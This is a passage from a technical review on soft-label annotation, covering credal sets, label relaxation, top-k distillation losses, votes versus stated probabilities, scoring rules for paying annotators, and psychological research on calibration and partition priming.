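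Zeros cause more trouble when a researcher scores the label itself. The log score treats a distribution as a forecast, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the example picture turned out to be a frog, the T2 uniform label would get a penalty of 4.38, while the T2 clamped label would get an infinite one. The Brier score would give them nearly equal penalties, 1.51 and 1.54. An annotator could plausibly rule out the right answer, since Collins and colleagues' annotators left the official label out of their top two about 8% of the time, and some of them probably ruled it out as well. Averaging labels across annotators can remove the zero. If five annotators exclude frog and a sixth leaves it at 5%, the average is 0.8% and the penalty is 4.8.

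Zeros in a label also limit which distances can be used. The KL divergence is finite for a clamped label when the human distribution comes first, as in the table. If the model's distribution comes first, the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives an excluded category some probability, as ordinary classifiers always do.

Averaging labels from more annotators reduces random errors but not the errors that redistribution introduces, because the same rule produces the same error every time. If six annotators all give the answer in the example, T2 uniform puts 1.25% on frog in each label, and the average is still 1.25%.

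### Training on every distribution that fits the answer

Researchers can avoid filling in numbers by keeping the whole set of distributions that agree with the annotator's answer. In the example, truck has 70%, automobile 20% and the animals 0%, while airplane and ship can divide the last 10% in any way. Such a set is usually called a credal set. It is normally convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it.

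The simplest case is a partial label, which lists candidate categories, one of them correct, without giving numbers. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) adds other plausible candidates to training labels that may be wrong. If truck and automobile are both fully plausible, the credal set contains 100% truck, 100% automobile and every mixture of the two.

*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a set of distributions by giving an upper limit on each category's probability. At least one limit has to be 100%, since otherwise there might be no distribution that fits. The method comes from possibility theory, where the limit for a group of categories is the highest limit in the group. A researcher could therefore encode the example with limits of 100% for truck, 30% for automobile, 10% each for airplane and ship, and 0 for the animals. The set contains every distribution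 with at least 70% on truck, at most 10% on airplane and ship together, and nothing on the animals. A ranking with rough numbers would be enough to set these limits.

Label relaxation needs only one category and one number. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) credits it to Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021). For a label y, the permitted distributions are those that put at most α on all other categories combined:

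$$Q^{\alpha}(y) = \Bigl\{p : \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \le \alpha\Bigr\}$$

A prediction inside the set has zero loss. *probly* (2026) defines the loss of a prediction outside the set as its smallest KL divergence from any permitted distribution. With α = 0.3 and the label "truck", the model in the table has no loss because it gives truck 80%. Its divergence is 0.59 under T1 uniform, which uses the same single number from the annotator. A model that gives truck only 60% has a relaxation loss of about 0.02. The nearest permitted distribution raises truck to 70% and shrinks the other categories without changing the model's ratios between them.

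The drawback of label relaxation is that it treats "70%" as "at least 70%". A model that gives truck 99% also has zero loss, so training never uses the annotator's doubt to correct overconfidence. Label smoothing does penalise such a prediction. Spreading 10% of the probability evenly over all ten categories gives a target of 91% for truck and 1% for each other category, although the equal split among the other nine is as arbitrary as in T1 uniform.

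A credal set also gives a range of possible losses, as *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) shows. The paper treats the top category's probability as a minimum and leaves the rest free. Cross-entropy is linear in the label's probabilities, so the loss is highest when all the free probability goes to the model's least likely category and lowest when it goes to the most likely one. For the model in the table and a minimum of 70% for truck, the worst label has 30% on an animal, with a loss of 2.229, and the best has 100% on truck, with a loss of 0.223. If the annotator ticks "definitely not" for the animals, the worst label puts the 30% on airplane or ship and its loss falls to 1.330, which removes nearly half of the range.

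Wang and Chau train one classifier with two outputs, one against the worst-case labels and one against the best-case labels. The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures how much the incomplete annotation matters. Their guarantee on the classifier's error requires the true label distribution to lie inside the set. An annotator breaks that condition by entering 70% when 50% would be right, or by wrongly excluding a category. A lower minimum makes the condition easier to meet but gives the model less to learn from, and the most ambiguous images have the lowest minimums. Wang and Chau built their sets by loosening complete distributions, such as vote shares, so their experiments don't show how well the method works on answers that were incomplete from the start.

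### Evidence from truncated teacher outputs

Developers of language models face a similar problem in distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The categories are the tokens (words and word fragments) that a model can produce next, and there are often more than 100,000 of them. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. Developers therefore often keep only the k highest probabilities. The discarded probabilities can be computed, unlike those an annotator leaves unstated, so researchers can measure what is lost with each shortcut.

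Leaving the missing probabilities at zero makes the student overconfident, even if nobody rescales the rest. If the stored probabilities add up to $a$, the derivative of the loss for token i is

$$a\,q_i - t_i$$

where $q_i$ is the student's probability and $t_i$ the teacher's stored one, or zero for a discarded token. Training therefore settles at $q_i = t_i / a$. If a researcher trained on truck 70%, automobile 20% and zeros elsewhere, the model would move towards 78% and 22%. For any single label, keeping the k largest probabilities gives the smallest possible total error of any choice of k. But the errors always go in the same direction, so more training data doesn't cancel them out.

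Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters on web text, using a teacher with 3 billion. A student trained on only the teacher's top three tokens had a calibration error of 10.6% and an average loss on text of 3.04, compared with a loss of 2.81 for training on hard labels alone. The next table compares ways to handle the missing probability. The partial methods keep the top 50 tokens, except for random sampling, which stores about 12 per position.

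| Training target | Loss on text | Calibration error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels only | 2.81 | 1.2 |
| Top 50, rest discarded | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| Top 50, rest spread evenly | 2.85 | 0.4 |
| Top 50, rest in one shared bucket | 2.77 | 0.4 |
| Top 50, rest given to the correct token | 2.76 | 1.3 |
| About 12 tokens sampled at random | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| All teacher probabilities | 2.75 | 0.7 |

Spreading the remainder evenly, the equivalent of uniform redistribution, corrected the overconfidence, but the student predicted text worse than one trained on hard labels. Token probabilities fall off steeply, and an even spread gives absurd tokens as much probability as reasonable ones. With the shared bucket, which Anshumann and colleagues call a "ghost token", the student only has to put the right total probability on the unlisted tokens. The listed tokens get the same training signal as with the full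 distribution, and the student can divide the rest in any way.

A soft label with a bucket would work the same way. The example answer would become 70% truck, 20% automobile and 10% "airplane or ship", with no need to guess how the 10% divides between airplane and ship. With ten categories, the gain over T2 clamped would usually be small, because dividing the leftover probability between two categories leaves little room for error. The gain could be larger with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, where an even spread would give probability to hundreds of absurd answers.

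Random sampling worked best for its size because it is unbiased. It draws tokens in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear occasionally and the labels match those probabilities on average. Annotation forms have no direct equivalent, since people asked for the most probable category don't choose one at random in proportion to their beliefs.

Some developers rescale the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's, so that both add up to 1 over the stored tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the loss then does not constrain the total probability of the unlisted tokens. A model with 35% on truck, 10% on automobile and 55% on animals would fit the example answer perfectly, because it has the right ratio of truck to automobile. In the paper's twelve-token example, the student's unlisted probability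 rises from 20% to 60% while the loss stays at zero. The effect was smaller in training. After 500 steps on a teacher's top 256 tokens, a student put 7.8% of its probability outside them, compared with 2.2% for the teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Standard training on soft labels avoids this problem because it compares the label with the model's complete output.

Researchers disagree about how much truncation matters in practice. Khanbayov and Kurban cite several studies that found it harmless or helpful, and in two of their own five comparisons, students trained on the top 1,024 tokens did better than students trained on all tokens. Raising k from 64 to 1,024 improved one student's match with its teacher by a factor of 1.13, while the choice of teacher and student changed the match by a factor of 1.92. The results transfer only partly to annotation. Anshumann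 and colleagues' teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, so restoring its missing probabilities was bound to help. But an annotator's 70% may be wrong, and then a better rule for distributing the other 30% corrects only part of the label.

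## What theory says about votes and stated probabilities

An annotator's honestly stated probabilities can differ from the vote distribution. A vote distribution estimates the share of people who would choose each category, while an average of stated probabilities estimates how likely people think each category is. In the 51/49 case that Collins and colleagues describe, collecting more votes or more stated probabilities doesn't bring the two closer.

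### Votes and beliefs as targets

Real annotators differ in their beliefs, so the gap is usually smaller. The table gives the percentage for "truck" in three invented groups, whose members all choose between truck and automobile.

| Beliefs in "truck" | Average belief | Votes if everyone picks the likelier category | Votes if everyone picks at random, in proportion to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51% | 51 | 100 | 51 |
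| Bell curve around 60%, standard deviation 10 points | 60 | 84 | 60 |
| Half at 95%, half at 45% | 70 | 50 | 70 |

Votes exaggerate the average belief in the first two groups. In the third group they understate it, because everyone whose belief is 45% votes for automobile.

With third-person framing, people predict the votes, so a perfect forecaster in the first group would answer 100/0 if everyone picks the likelier category. The better people are at forecasting, the less their answers reflect their own doubt. Chung and colleagues graded all their question formats against 50 single votes per face, so an honest first-person answer counted as an error wherever beliefs and votes differed.

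The last column of the table describes probability matching, in which a person who is 70% sure of an answer gives it only 70% of the time. If annotators behave like this, votes and average beliefs agree in expectation and the 51/49 problem disappears. Psychologists have found evidence for and against this behaviour. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) asked 146 people to point to the sources of brief flashes and bursts of noise. Probability matching was the best fit for 82 of the 110 people whose data clearly favoured one strategy. However, the matching applied to a hidden step, judging whether the light and the sound had a common source, and not to the answer itself.

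Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested matching by showing people the same trials twice. Someone who matches a 70/30 belief gives the same answer both times only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who picks the likelier answer changes it only if their perception of the picture changes. Three practised observers, who judged the order of a black and a white spot hidden in visual noise, were more consistent than matching predicts. The evidence from 22 beginners was weaker, and Murray and colleagues do not rule out that inexperienced people match. Crowd workers are more like the beginners, and neither experiment involved naming objects in photographs. The unanimous 51/49 vote is therefore best treated as a limiting case.

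### Comparing the errors

Suppose a researcher wants to know the share p of people who would call an image a truck. A single vote is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1−p). The average of M independent votes is an unbiased estimate of p, with mean squared error p(1−p)/M.

A stated probability can be written as $x_m = p + b + e_m$, where b is an error that all annotators share and $e_m$ is annotator m's own error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average of M such answers is $p + b + \bar e$, and its mean squared error is

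$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(b+\bar e)^2\bigr] = b^2 + \frac{s^2}{M}$$

The next table works this out for p = 0.7. The values of s and b are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

| Labels for one image | Mean squared error | Its square root, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 0.0041 | 6.4 |
| 6 votes | 0.0350 | 18.7 |
| 6 stated probabilities, s = 0.2, b = 0 | 0.0067 | 8.2 |
| 6 stated probabilities, s = 0.2, b = 0.05 | 0.0092 | 9.6 |

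Six stated probabilities are about as accurate as 31 votes if they are unbiased, and about as accurate as 23 if they have a bias of 5 points. As with the errors from redistribution, averaging more answers can't remove the bias, because every answer contains the same bias b. Even with unlimited annotators, the squared error stays at 0.05² = 0.0025, the same as with 84 votes.

The term b includes any systematic difference from the target, even when nobody has made a mistake. In the second group of the earlier table, honest beliefs average 60% while 84% of people vote for truck. As an estimate of the vote share, those beliefs have a bias of −24 points, and the average of three votes has a smaller expected squared error than the average of any number of stated beliefs. If the researcher wants the average belief instead, the votes are biased by the same amount in the other direction. People's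 stated probabilities also contain errors of judgment, such as overconfidence, which add to b.

The advantage of stated probabilities is largest for ambiguous images. At p = 0.98, a vote has a variance of only 0.02, compared with 0.04 for a stated probability with s = 0.2. The stated probability would then be worth half a vote, although people probably vary less on images that clear. The comparison is also per person and ignores the time each answer takes, and Collins and colleagues' form takes many times longer than a click.

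### What a learner gains from the extra detail

A distribution also shows which categories resemble each other. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) measures how much this helps a model that represents images as points, with similar images close together and a central point for each category. It counts how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a set of labels reveals.

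With k categories, a hard label reveals that one centre is nearer to the image than the other k − 1. A soft label ranks all the centres, which gives k(k−1)/2 comparisons. For ten categories, that is 9 against 45. Labels on different images also show which image is nearer to a given centre. For n images, the totals are

$$T_{\text{hard}} = n(k-1) + n^2\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr), \qquad T_{\text{soft}} = \frac{kn(k+n-2)}{2}$$

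Dividing these totals by the number of possible comparisons gives the share of the structure that the labels reveal.

| Images | Categories | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5% | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

With one image per category, the share of comparisons that soft labels reveal stays near a quarter as the problem grows, while the share that hard labels reveal shrinks towards zero. With many images per category, both shares shrink at the same rate, which Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest may be why hard labels work well on very large datasets. Soft labels still reveal about 5.5 times as many comparisons in the last row, so the case for hard labels also depends on price. The paper assumes that a soft label costs k times as much as a hard label, or ten times as much here.

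These counts overstate how much human soft labels reveal, because they assume that each label ranks every category correctly. The T2 clamped label from the earlier example (truck 70%, automobile 20%, airplane and ship 5% each, and six animals at zero) has so many ties that it reveals only 29 of the 45 comparisons. The paper also underestimates the effect of noise. If a share ε of the comparisons is wrong, the paper multiplies the total by 1 − ε, as if the wrong ones were missing. At ε = 0.5 the comparisons are random and contain no information, but the formula still counts half of them.

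### Keeping the votes or collapsing them

Training on the majority label discards the spread of votes for each image. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out the consequences in *How many labelers do you have?*, assuming two categories and annotators who vote independently and follow the same linear rule. If 70% of people would say "truck", the majority of five annotators says "truck" 84% of the time, and the majority of 51 does so more than 99% of the time. A model trained on majority labels learns these higher probabilities, while a model trained on all the votes learns the 70%. With majority labels, hiring more annotators per image therefore makes the model more overconfident about what one person would say, and its scores grow roughly with the square root of the number of annotators.

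Using all the votes also locates the boundary between the categories more precisely than using majority labels, if the model has the right formula for turning scores into vote shares. Going from 4 to 16 annotators per image then cuts the variance of the estimated boundary to about a quarter with all votes, but only to about half with majority labels. If the formula is wrong, extra annotators no longer reduce this variance much with all votes, but still reduce it at the slower rate with majority labels. Majority labels can therefore be safer for someone who only needs the top category and can't model the annotators well, though they are a poor choice for calibration in either case.

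### One sampled label or the whole distribution

A soft label can enter the loss as separate votes instead of a distribution. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so averaging the loss over all the votes gives exactly the loss on the vote distribution. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that drawing a single label at random has the same effect on average.

Let p be the annotator distribution, q the model's probabilities and y a category drawn from p. The expected loss is

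$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q_y] = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k = H(p,q)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores is $q - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list with 1 for category y and 0 for the others. On average, $e_y$ contains a 1 for category k with frequency $p_k$, so its mean is p and the expected gradient is q − p, the same as for the soft label. Since q is fixed while y is drawn, all the extra variation comes from $e_y$:

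$$\operatorname{Cov}(q - e_y) = \operatorname{Cov}(e_y) = \operatorname{Diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries are $p_k(1-p_k)$, the variance of a single vote. Different categories $i$ and $j$ have covariance $-p_ip_j$, because drawing one rules out the other.

For example, suppose the label is 65% truck, 25% automobile and 10% ship, and the model says 80%, 15% and 5%. The soft label gives the gradient (0.15, −0.10, −0.05). A sampled label gives one of three gradients:

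| Sampled label | Probability | Truck | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.65 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Automobile | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.85 | 0.05 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The sampling noise has a total variance of $1 - \sum_k p_k^2 = 0.505$, much larger than the squared length of the soft-label gradient, which is 0.035. For a 99/1 label the variance would be 0.02, so the noise is concentrated on images that people disagree about.

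The proof requires drawing a new label each time the model trains on the image. A researcher who draws one label at the start and keeps it has an ordinary hard-labelled dataset, which a large network can memorise. Even when the gradients are equal on average, noise can lead training to a different final model. However, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found similar accuracy and calibration when they had the full vote distributions.

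The same argument applies to de-aggregated training, which uses one annotator's elicited soft label at a time. The expected gradient is the same as for the average label, and the gradient noise is usually smaller than with votes because each annotator's label spreads probability across classes. If de-aggregated training gives better results than training on the average label, the cause must be the noise or the path of training, since the target is the same.

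### Paying for honest probabilities

The error formula treats b as fixed, but the way annotators are paid can change it. A strictly proper scoring rule can be used to pay annotators as well as to evaluate models, because annotators then expect to earn the most only by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose an annotator believes 65/25/10 and considers exaggerating. The table shows the annotator's expected pay or penalty under three rules. The first pays in proportion to the probability placed on the right answer. The other two subtract a penalty, so lower numbers are better for those two.

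| Reported truck/automobile/ship | Linear payment | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65/25/10 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.857 |
| 80/15/5 | 0.563 | 0.540 | 0.919 |
| 100/0/0 | 0.650 | 0.700 | infinite |

The linear rule rewards the annotator for claiming certainty. Under proper rules such as Brier and log, an honest report has the lowest expected penalty, but the penalty rises only slightly for reports close to the honest one. If a bonus starts at 10 cents and loses 5 cents per unit of Brier penalty, reporting 80/15/5 instead of the honest answer costs the annotator less than a fifth of a cent on average. Proper rules also can't correct a sincere mistake. Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin (2015), in *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses*, cite experiments in which people stayed overconfident under such rules.

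All these rules, like any bonus for correct answers, need an outcome to score against. Researchers can mix in items with known answers and pay only for those, as long as annotators can't tell which they are. Ho, Frongillo and Chen (2016), in *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation*, also allow scoring with one extra, independent opinion about the item.

What honest annotators report depends on the outcome used to score them. Suppose everyone is 51% sure that an image shows a truck. If the score depends on what the vehicle really was, the best report is 51/49. If it depends on another person's vote, and that person picks the likelier category, the best report is 100/0 because the vote will be for truck. Scoring against votes therefore elicits a forecast of votes, even if the question asks for the annotator's own opinion.

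### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) pays people without needing to know the right answer. Each respondent gives a personal answer and predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer. For a respondent who answers k and predicts shares $y_j$, the score is

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who actually chose k, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is a log score for the respondent's own prediction, and is highest when it matches the actual shares.

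Suppose 60% of annotators answer "truck" and 40% "automobile", while the mean predictions were 70% and 30%. The first part of the score is log(0.6/0.7) = −0.15 for "truck" and log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 for "automobile". If α is 1, an annotator who predicted 70/30 loses 0.02 in the second part, while one who predicted 60/40 loses nothing.

Honest answers score well because people's own opinions are evidence about other people's. Someone who sees an automobile has reason to think that others see one too, and so expects "automobile" to be more common than the average respondent predicts. Prelec proved that an honest answer maximises the expected score if the group is large and everyone else is honest, reasons by Bayes' rule and starts from the same assumptions. Each person gives only one vote and one forecast, though, so the score doesn't reward anyone for reporting a private 65/25/10 belief.

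The labelling studies used the truth serum's question about other people but not its payments. Chung and colleagues compare their "Imagine 100 crowd workers" wording to the truth serum, but they paid workers a flat fee. Each worker also answered from only one perspective, so the researchers didn't have both the personal answer and the forecast that the score requires. Collins and colleagues make the same comparison for their instructions, but they describe no truth-serum scoring for their bonus and did not collect the two answers separately. Prelec's proof therefore doesn't show that the answers in either dataset are honest, although annotators on a flat fee have no particular reason to lie.

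### Paying for the closest guess

Ugander and colleagues propose a rule that is easier to explain. People make several guesses at a number, such as the population of a city, and their payment depends only on the distance between the true value and the closest guess. The less sure people are, the more they will spread out their guesses.

If an annotator gives two guesses and their belief is symmetric, with a single peak and thin enough tails (formally, log-concave), the best guesses are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the belief. Each guess covers one half of the distribution, and the median of that half is the point with the smallest average distance to it. If an annotator believes that about 65 out of 100 people will choose "truck", with a standard deviation of 10, the best guesses are about 58 and 72.

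In experiments by Ugander and colleagues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people placed their two guesses much as they did when they were asked for a 25%–75% interval and paid accordingly. Giving more weight to people with narrower ranges also reduced the error of the group's estimate. The rule would suit third-person questions, since a researcher can collect votes on a few images and score the predicted shares against them. It doesn't work directly on categories such as "truck" and "frog", because there is no measurable distance between them.

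### Choosing a question for the answers it will combine

A single stated probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) studies people who have each seen some random draws from an unknown distribution. In the simplest version, someone who has seen two trucks and one automobile gives the next vehicle a 67% chance of being a truck, and so does someone who has seen twenty trucks and ten automobiles. If a second person has seen one truck and four automobiles, pooling the evidence gives a 38% chance of a truck in the first case and 60% in the second. A researcher who has only the stated probabilities can't tell which figure is right.

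Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each item has one true category and that everyone's evidence consists of independent glimpses of equal, known reliability. You can then work out from a stated probability how many more glimpses favoured one category than another, and add up these differences across people. If a glimpse is right 80% of the time and the two categories start out equally likely, someone who glimpses a truck once will report 80%. Two people who each report 80% have two such glimpses between them, so the combined probability is 94%, whereas averaging would give 80%. Averaging is still the right way to describe people's average belief. The 94% is too high if the two annotators share their evidence, as people looking at the same blurred photograph largely do.

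If the researcher can ask only a yes-or-no question about whether a probability is above some threshold, the best threshold depends on how many people answer. For one person it is 50%. For a large group, Ho and colleagues found by numerical calculation that it should equal the probability before anyone has looked. They tested this with 200 workers and 20 blurred pictures of textures, after telling the workers that 80% of the pictures showed carpet and the rest granite. One group chose between "carpet" and "granite", while the other said whether the chance of carpet was more than 80%.

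A worker who thinks the picture favours granite by two to one should still think carpet is 67% likely, because carpet was so common to begin with. The worker's answer to the first question is therefore a vote for carpet, while the answer to the second shows that the picture pointed towards granite. The bonuses were set to match the questions. The first group earned 4 cents for each correct answer on five randomly chosen pictures. The second earned 2 cents for a correct answer on carpet and 8 cents on granite, which makes "more than 80%" the better choice exactly when the worker believes it.

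The second group chose granite more often, and its answers, weighted according to the model, identified the textures more accurately than a majority vote of the first group. Using the weighted method on the first group's answers, or a majority vote on the second's, gave larger errors. The goal was to find the one correct texture. If the answers to the 80% question were used to make a soft label instead, counting them as ordinary votes would be misleading, because a worker who thinks carpet is 67% likely would count as a vote for granite.

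## How people report probabilities: experiments on judgment

Six stated probabilities can replace twenty or thirty votes only if the errors that annotators share are small. Psychologists have measured such errors since the 1950s, mostly by asking people about general knowledge, the populations of countries and stock prices. They rarely used ambiguous photographs, so the direction of the errors they found probably carries over to image labelling better than the size.

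### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews the early experiments. In a common design, people answer a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and state a probability from 50% to 100% that they are right. The researcher checks their calibration as one would a model's, by comparing the stated probabilities with the share of correct answers.

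People who know very little are usually overconfident. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, 53% of the answers were right, but the average stated probability was 68%. For predictions of whether stocks would rise or fall, the figures were 47% and 65%. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* adds that overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises, and that people often become underconfident once they get more than 80% right.

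Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while the average stated probability ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated (0.91), so people notice how hard a task is but adjust their probabilities too little. To rule out the possibility that sorting questions by difficulty afterwards had produced this pattern, the researchers gave a hard test to 48 new people and an easy one to 45 others, and found nearly the same result.

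If annotators behave this way, their soft labels will be too confident for blurred images and not confident enough for clear ones. This error would show up in KL divergence but hardly at all in entropy correlation.

The choice of questions affects these results. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about "deceptive" items that most people get wrong, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A test with many of these items makes everybody look overconfident. Pavlovic and colleagues cite later work that found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions. Collins and colleagues chose most of their images because earlier voters had disagreed about them, so the set may contain more misleading pictures than usual, although the images were not trick questions.

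Two studies in the review asked for a whole distribution, as a soft-label form does. Sieber had 20 students give probabilities for all four answers to each of 20 exam questions. In 77% of their responses, they put everything on one answer, and 98.7% of those answers were right. Another group, told that the score would count towards their grade, put everything on one answer 90% of the time. In Staël von Holstein's study, people divided probability among five ranges of future stock prices. Only 40 of 7,896 distributions put everything on one range, and 12 of those 40 were right. The reliability of a label with 100% on one category can therefore vary widely between tasks.

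### Intervals and given categories

People are most overconfident when they have to state a range. For example, a researcher may ask for a low and a high estimate of Canada's population, chosen so that the true number has a 1% chance of being below the low estimate and a 1% chance of being above the high one. If people were well calibrated, the true number would fall outside the range 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time.

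Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards compared two question formats. One group gave values for fixed probabilities. The other gave probabilities for five fixed values of each quantity, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The second format is closer to an annotation form. The true value fell outside the 98% range in 34% of the first group's distributions but only 5% of the second group's. Each group had only seven to nine people, and the second group may have inferred the plausible range from the five values on the form. Pitz also found the second format better in a study of 44 students, but the first format did better in two small experiments with weather forecasters.

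Pavlovic and colleagues cite the interval results, but these are a weak reason to avoid numbers altogether, because annotation forms ask for the probability of a given category rather than for an interval.

### What a correction can repair

Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate poor calibration from lack of knowledge. Suppose a person gives N answers and uses the stated probability $r_t$ for $n_t$ of them. Let $c_t$ be the share of those that are right, and $\bar c$ the share right overall. Counting only the probability of the chosen answer, the score is

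$$\bar c(1-\bar c) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (r_t - c_t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (c_t - \bar c)^2$$

The middle term penalizes miscalibration. The last term, called resolution, rewards people for distinguishing the items they know from those they don't. Suppose an annotator says 90% for half the images and is right on 75% of them, and says 60% for the rest and is right on 55%. The score is 0.2275 + 0.0125 − 0.0100 = 0.2300. An equally accurate annotator who always said 65% would score 0.2275, slightly better, although those answers don't distinguish one image from another. Correcting the first annotator's numbers to 75% and 55% would lower the score to 0.2175, so badly calibrated numbers can be more useful than a constant once the researcher has corrected them.

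Phillips and Lichtenstein worked on a correction with two fitted numbers, A and B, where r is the stated probability and c the corrected one:

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = A + B\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If a person says 80% when 70% would be right, and 20% when 35% would be right, then A is 0.11 and B is 0.53. The formula then turns a stated 90% into 78%. With A = 0 and two categories, the formula is the same as temperature scaling, applied to a person's stated probabilities.

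Fitting the correction to one annotator takes many answers. In preliminary simulations, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that the person in this example could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test. Collins and colleagues' participants saw only 27 images each. A researcher could pool their 6,200 labels and fit one correction for everybody, which would reduce the error they share but not the differences between them. If the correction is fitted to the official labels, however, the corrected probabilities estimate the chance that an answer matches the official label, which may differ from the share of people who would choose that answer.

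### Possibilities that are missing from the list

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge what a list leaves out. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and asked how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one without branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so those failures belonged under "all other problems".

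People who saw the full tree assigned a total of 46.8% to "all other problems" and the three branches that the short tree left out. People who saw the short tree should have assigned about that much to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14.0%, compared with 7.8% in the full tree. Experienced mechanics also assigned it too little. People judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

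Later experiments found the same bias, now called pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the bias: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

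### The pull towards equal shares

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) argues that such explanations are incomplete. It proposes that people start by giving every displayed category equal probability and then adjust too little towards their actual beliefs. The bias appeared in all five of the paper's studies. It was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis showed it too.

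The wording of a question can change the categories people have in mind. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7. The first group gave higher probabilities, although the two questions mean the same thing.

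Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans. The table gives average answers in percent. The effect sizes are absolute differences, measured in standard deviations, and the 2003 figure of 0.55 covers the first three questions together.

| Question | Starting points | Two-way wording | Many-way wording | Effect in 2003 | Effect in 2025 |
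|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, one day | 1/2 or 1/7 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Sports | 1/2 or 1/7 | 27.7 | 25.1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Stock prices | 1/2 or 1/30 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Weather, five days of seven | 1/2 or 5/7 | 56.8 | 66.9 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Job offer | 1/2 or 1/10 | 59.9 | 47.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The stock-price difference could easily be chance, and the sports difference was significant on only one of two tests. In another experiment, which failed to replicate, the two-way wording made more people choose a risky bet on a stock over a sure payment in 2003 (23% against 11%) but not in 2025 (21% against 24%). The job question is probably the closest to annotation, because people first read part of a recommendation letter and so had some evidence. The wording still moved their average answer by 12 points.

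*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains the pull as a sensible response to thin evidence. In this model, people estimate a probability from a few instances that they call to mind, combined with a prior that treats all K categories alike. If $n_k$ of n instances favour category k, a standard estimate of this kind is

$$\frac{n_k + \alpha}{n + K\alpha}$$

where α is the weight of the prior on each category. With few instances, the answer stays near 1/K. Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the pull. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found it in people's lower and upper probabilities as well, so a credal set built from such answers would also depend on the categories shown.

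### Consequences for leftover mass

A simple version of the bias mixes a belief p with an equal share:

$$\text{report} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

The table applies it to the earlier 65/25/10 belief about the boxy vehicle, assuming that λ is 0.2.

| What the annotator has in mind | Truck | Automobile | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased belief | 65 | 25 | 10 |
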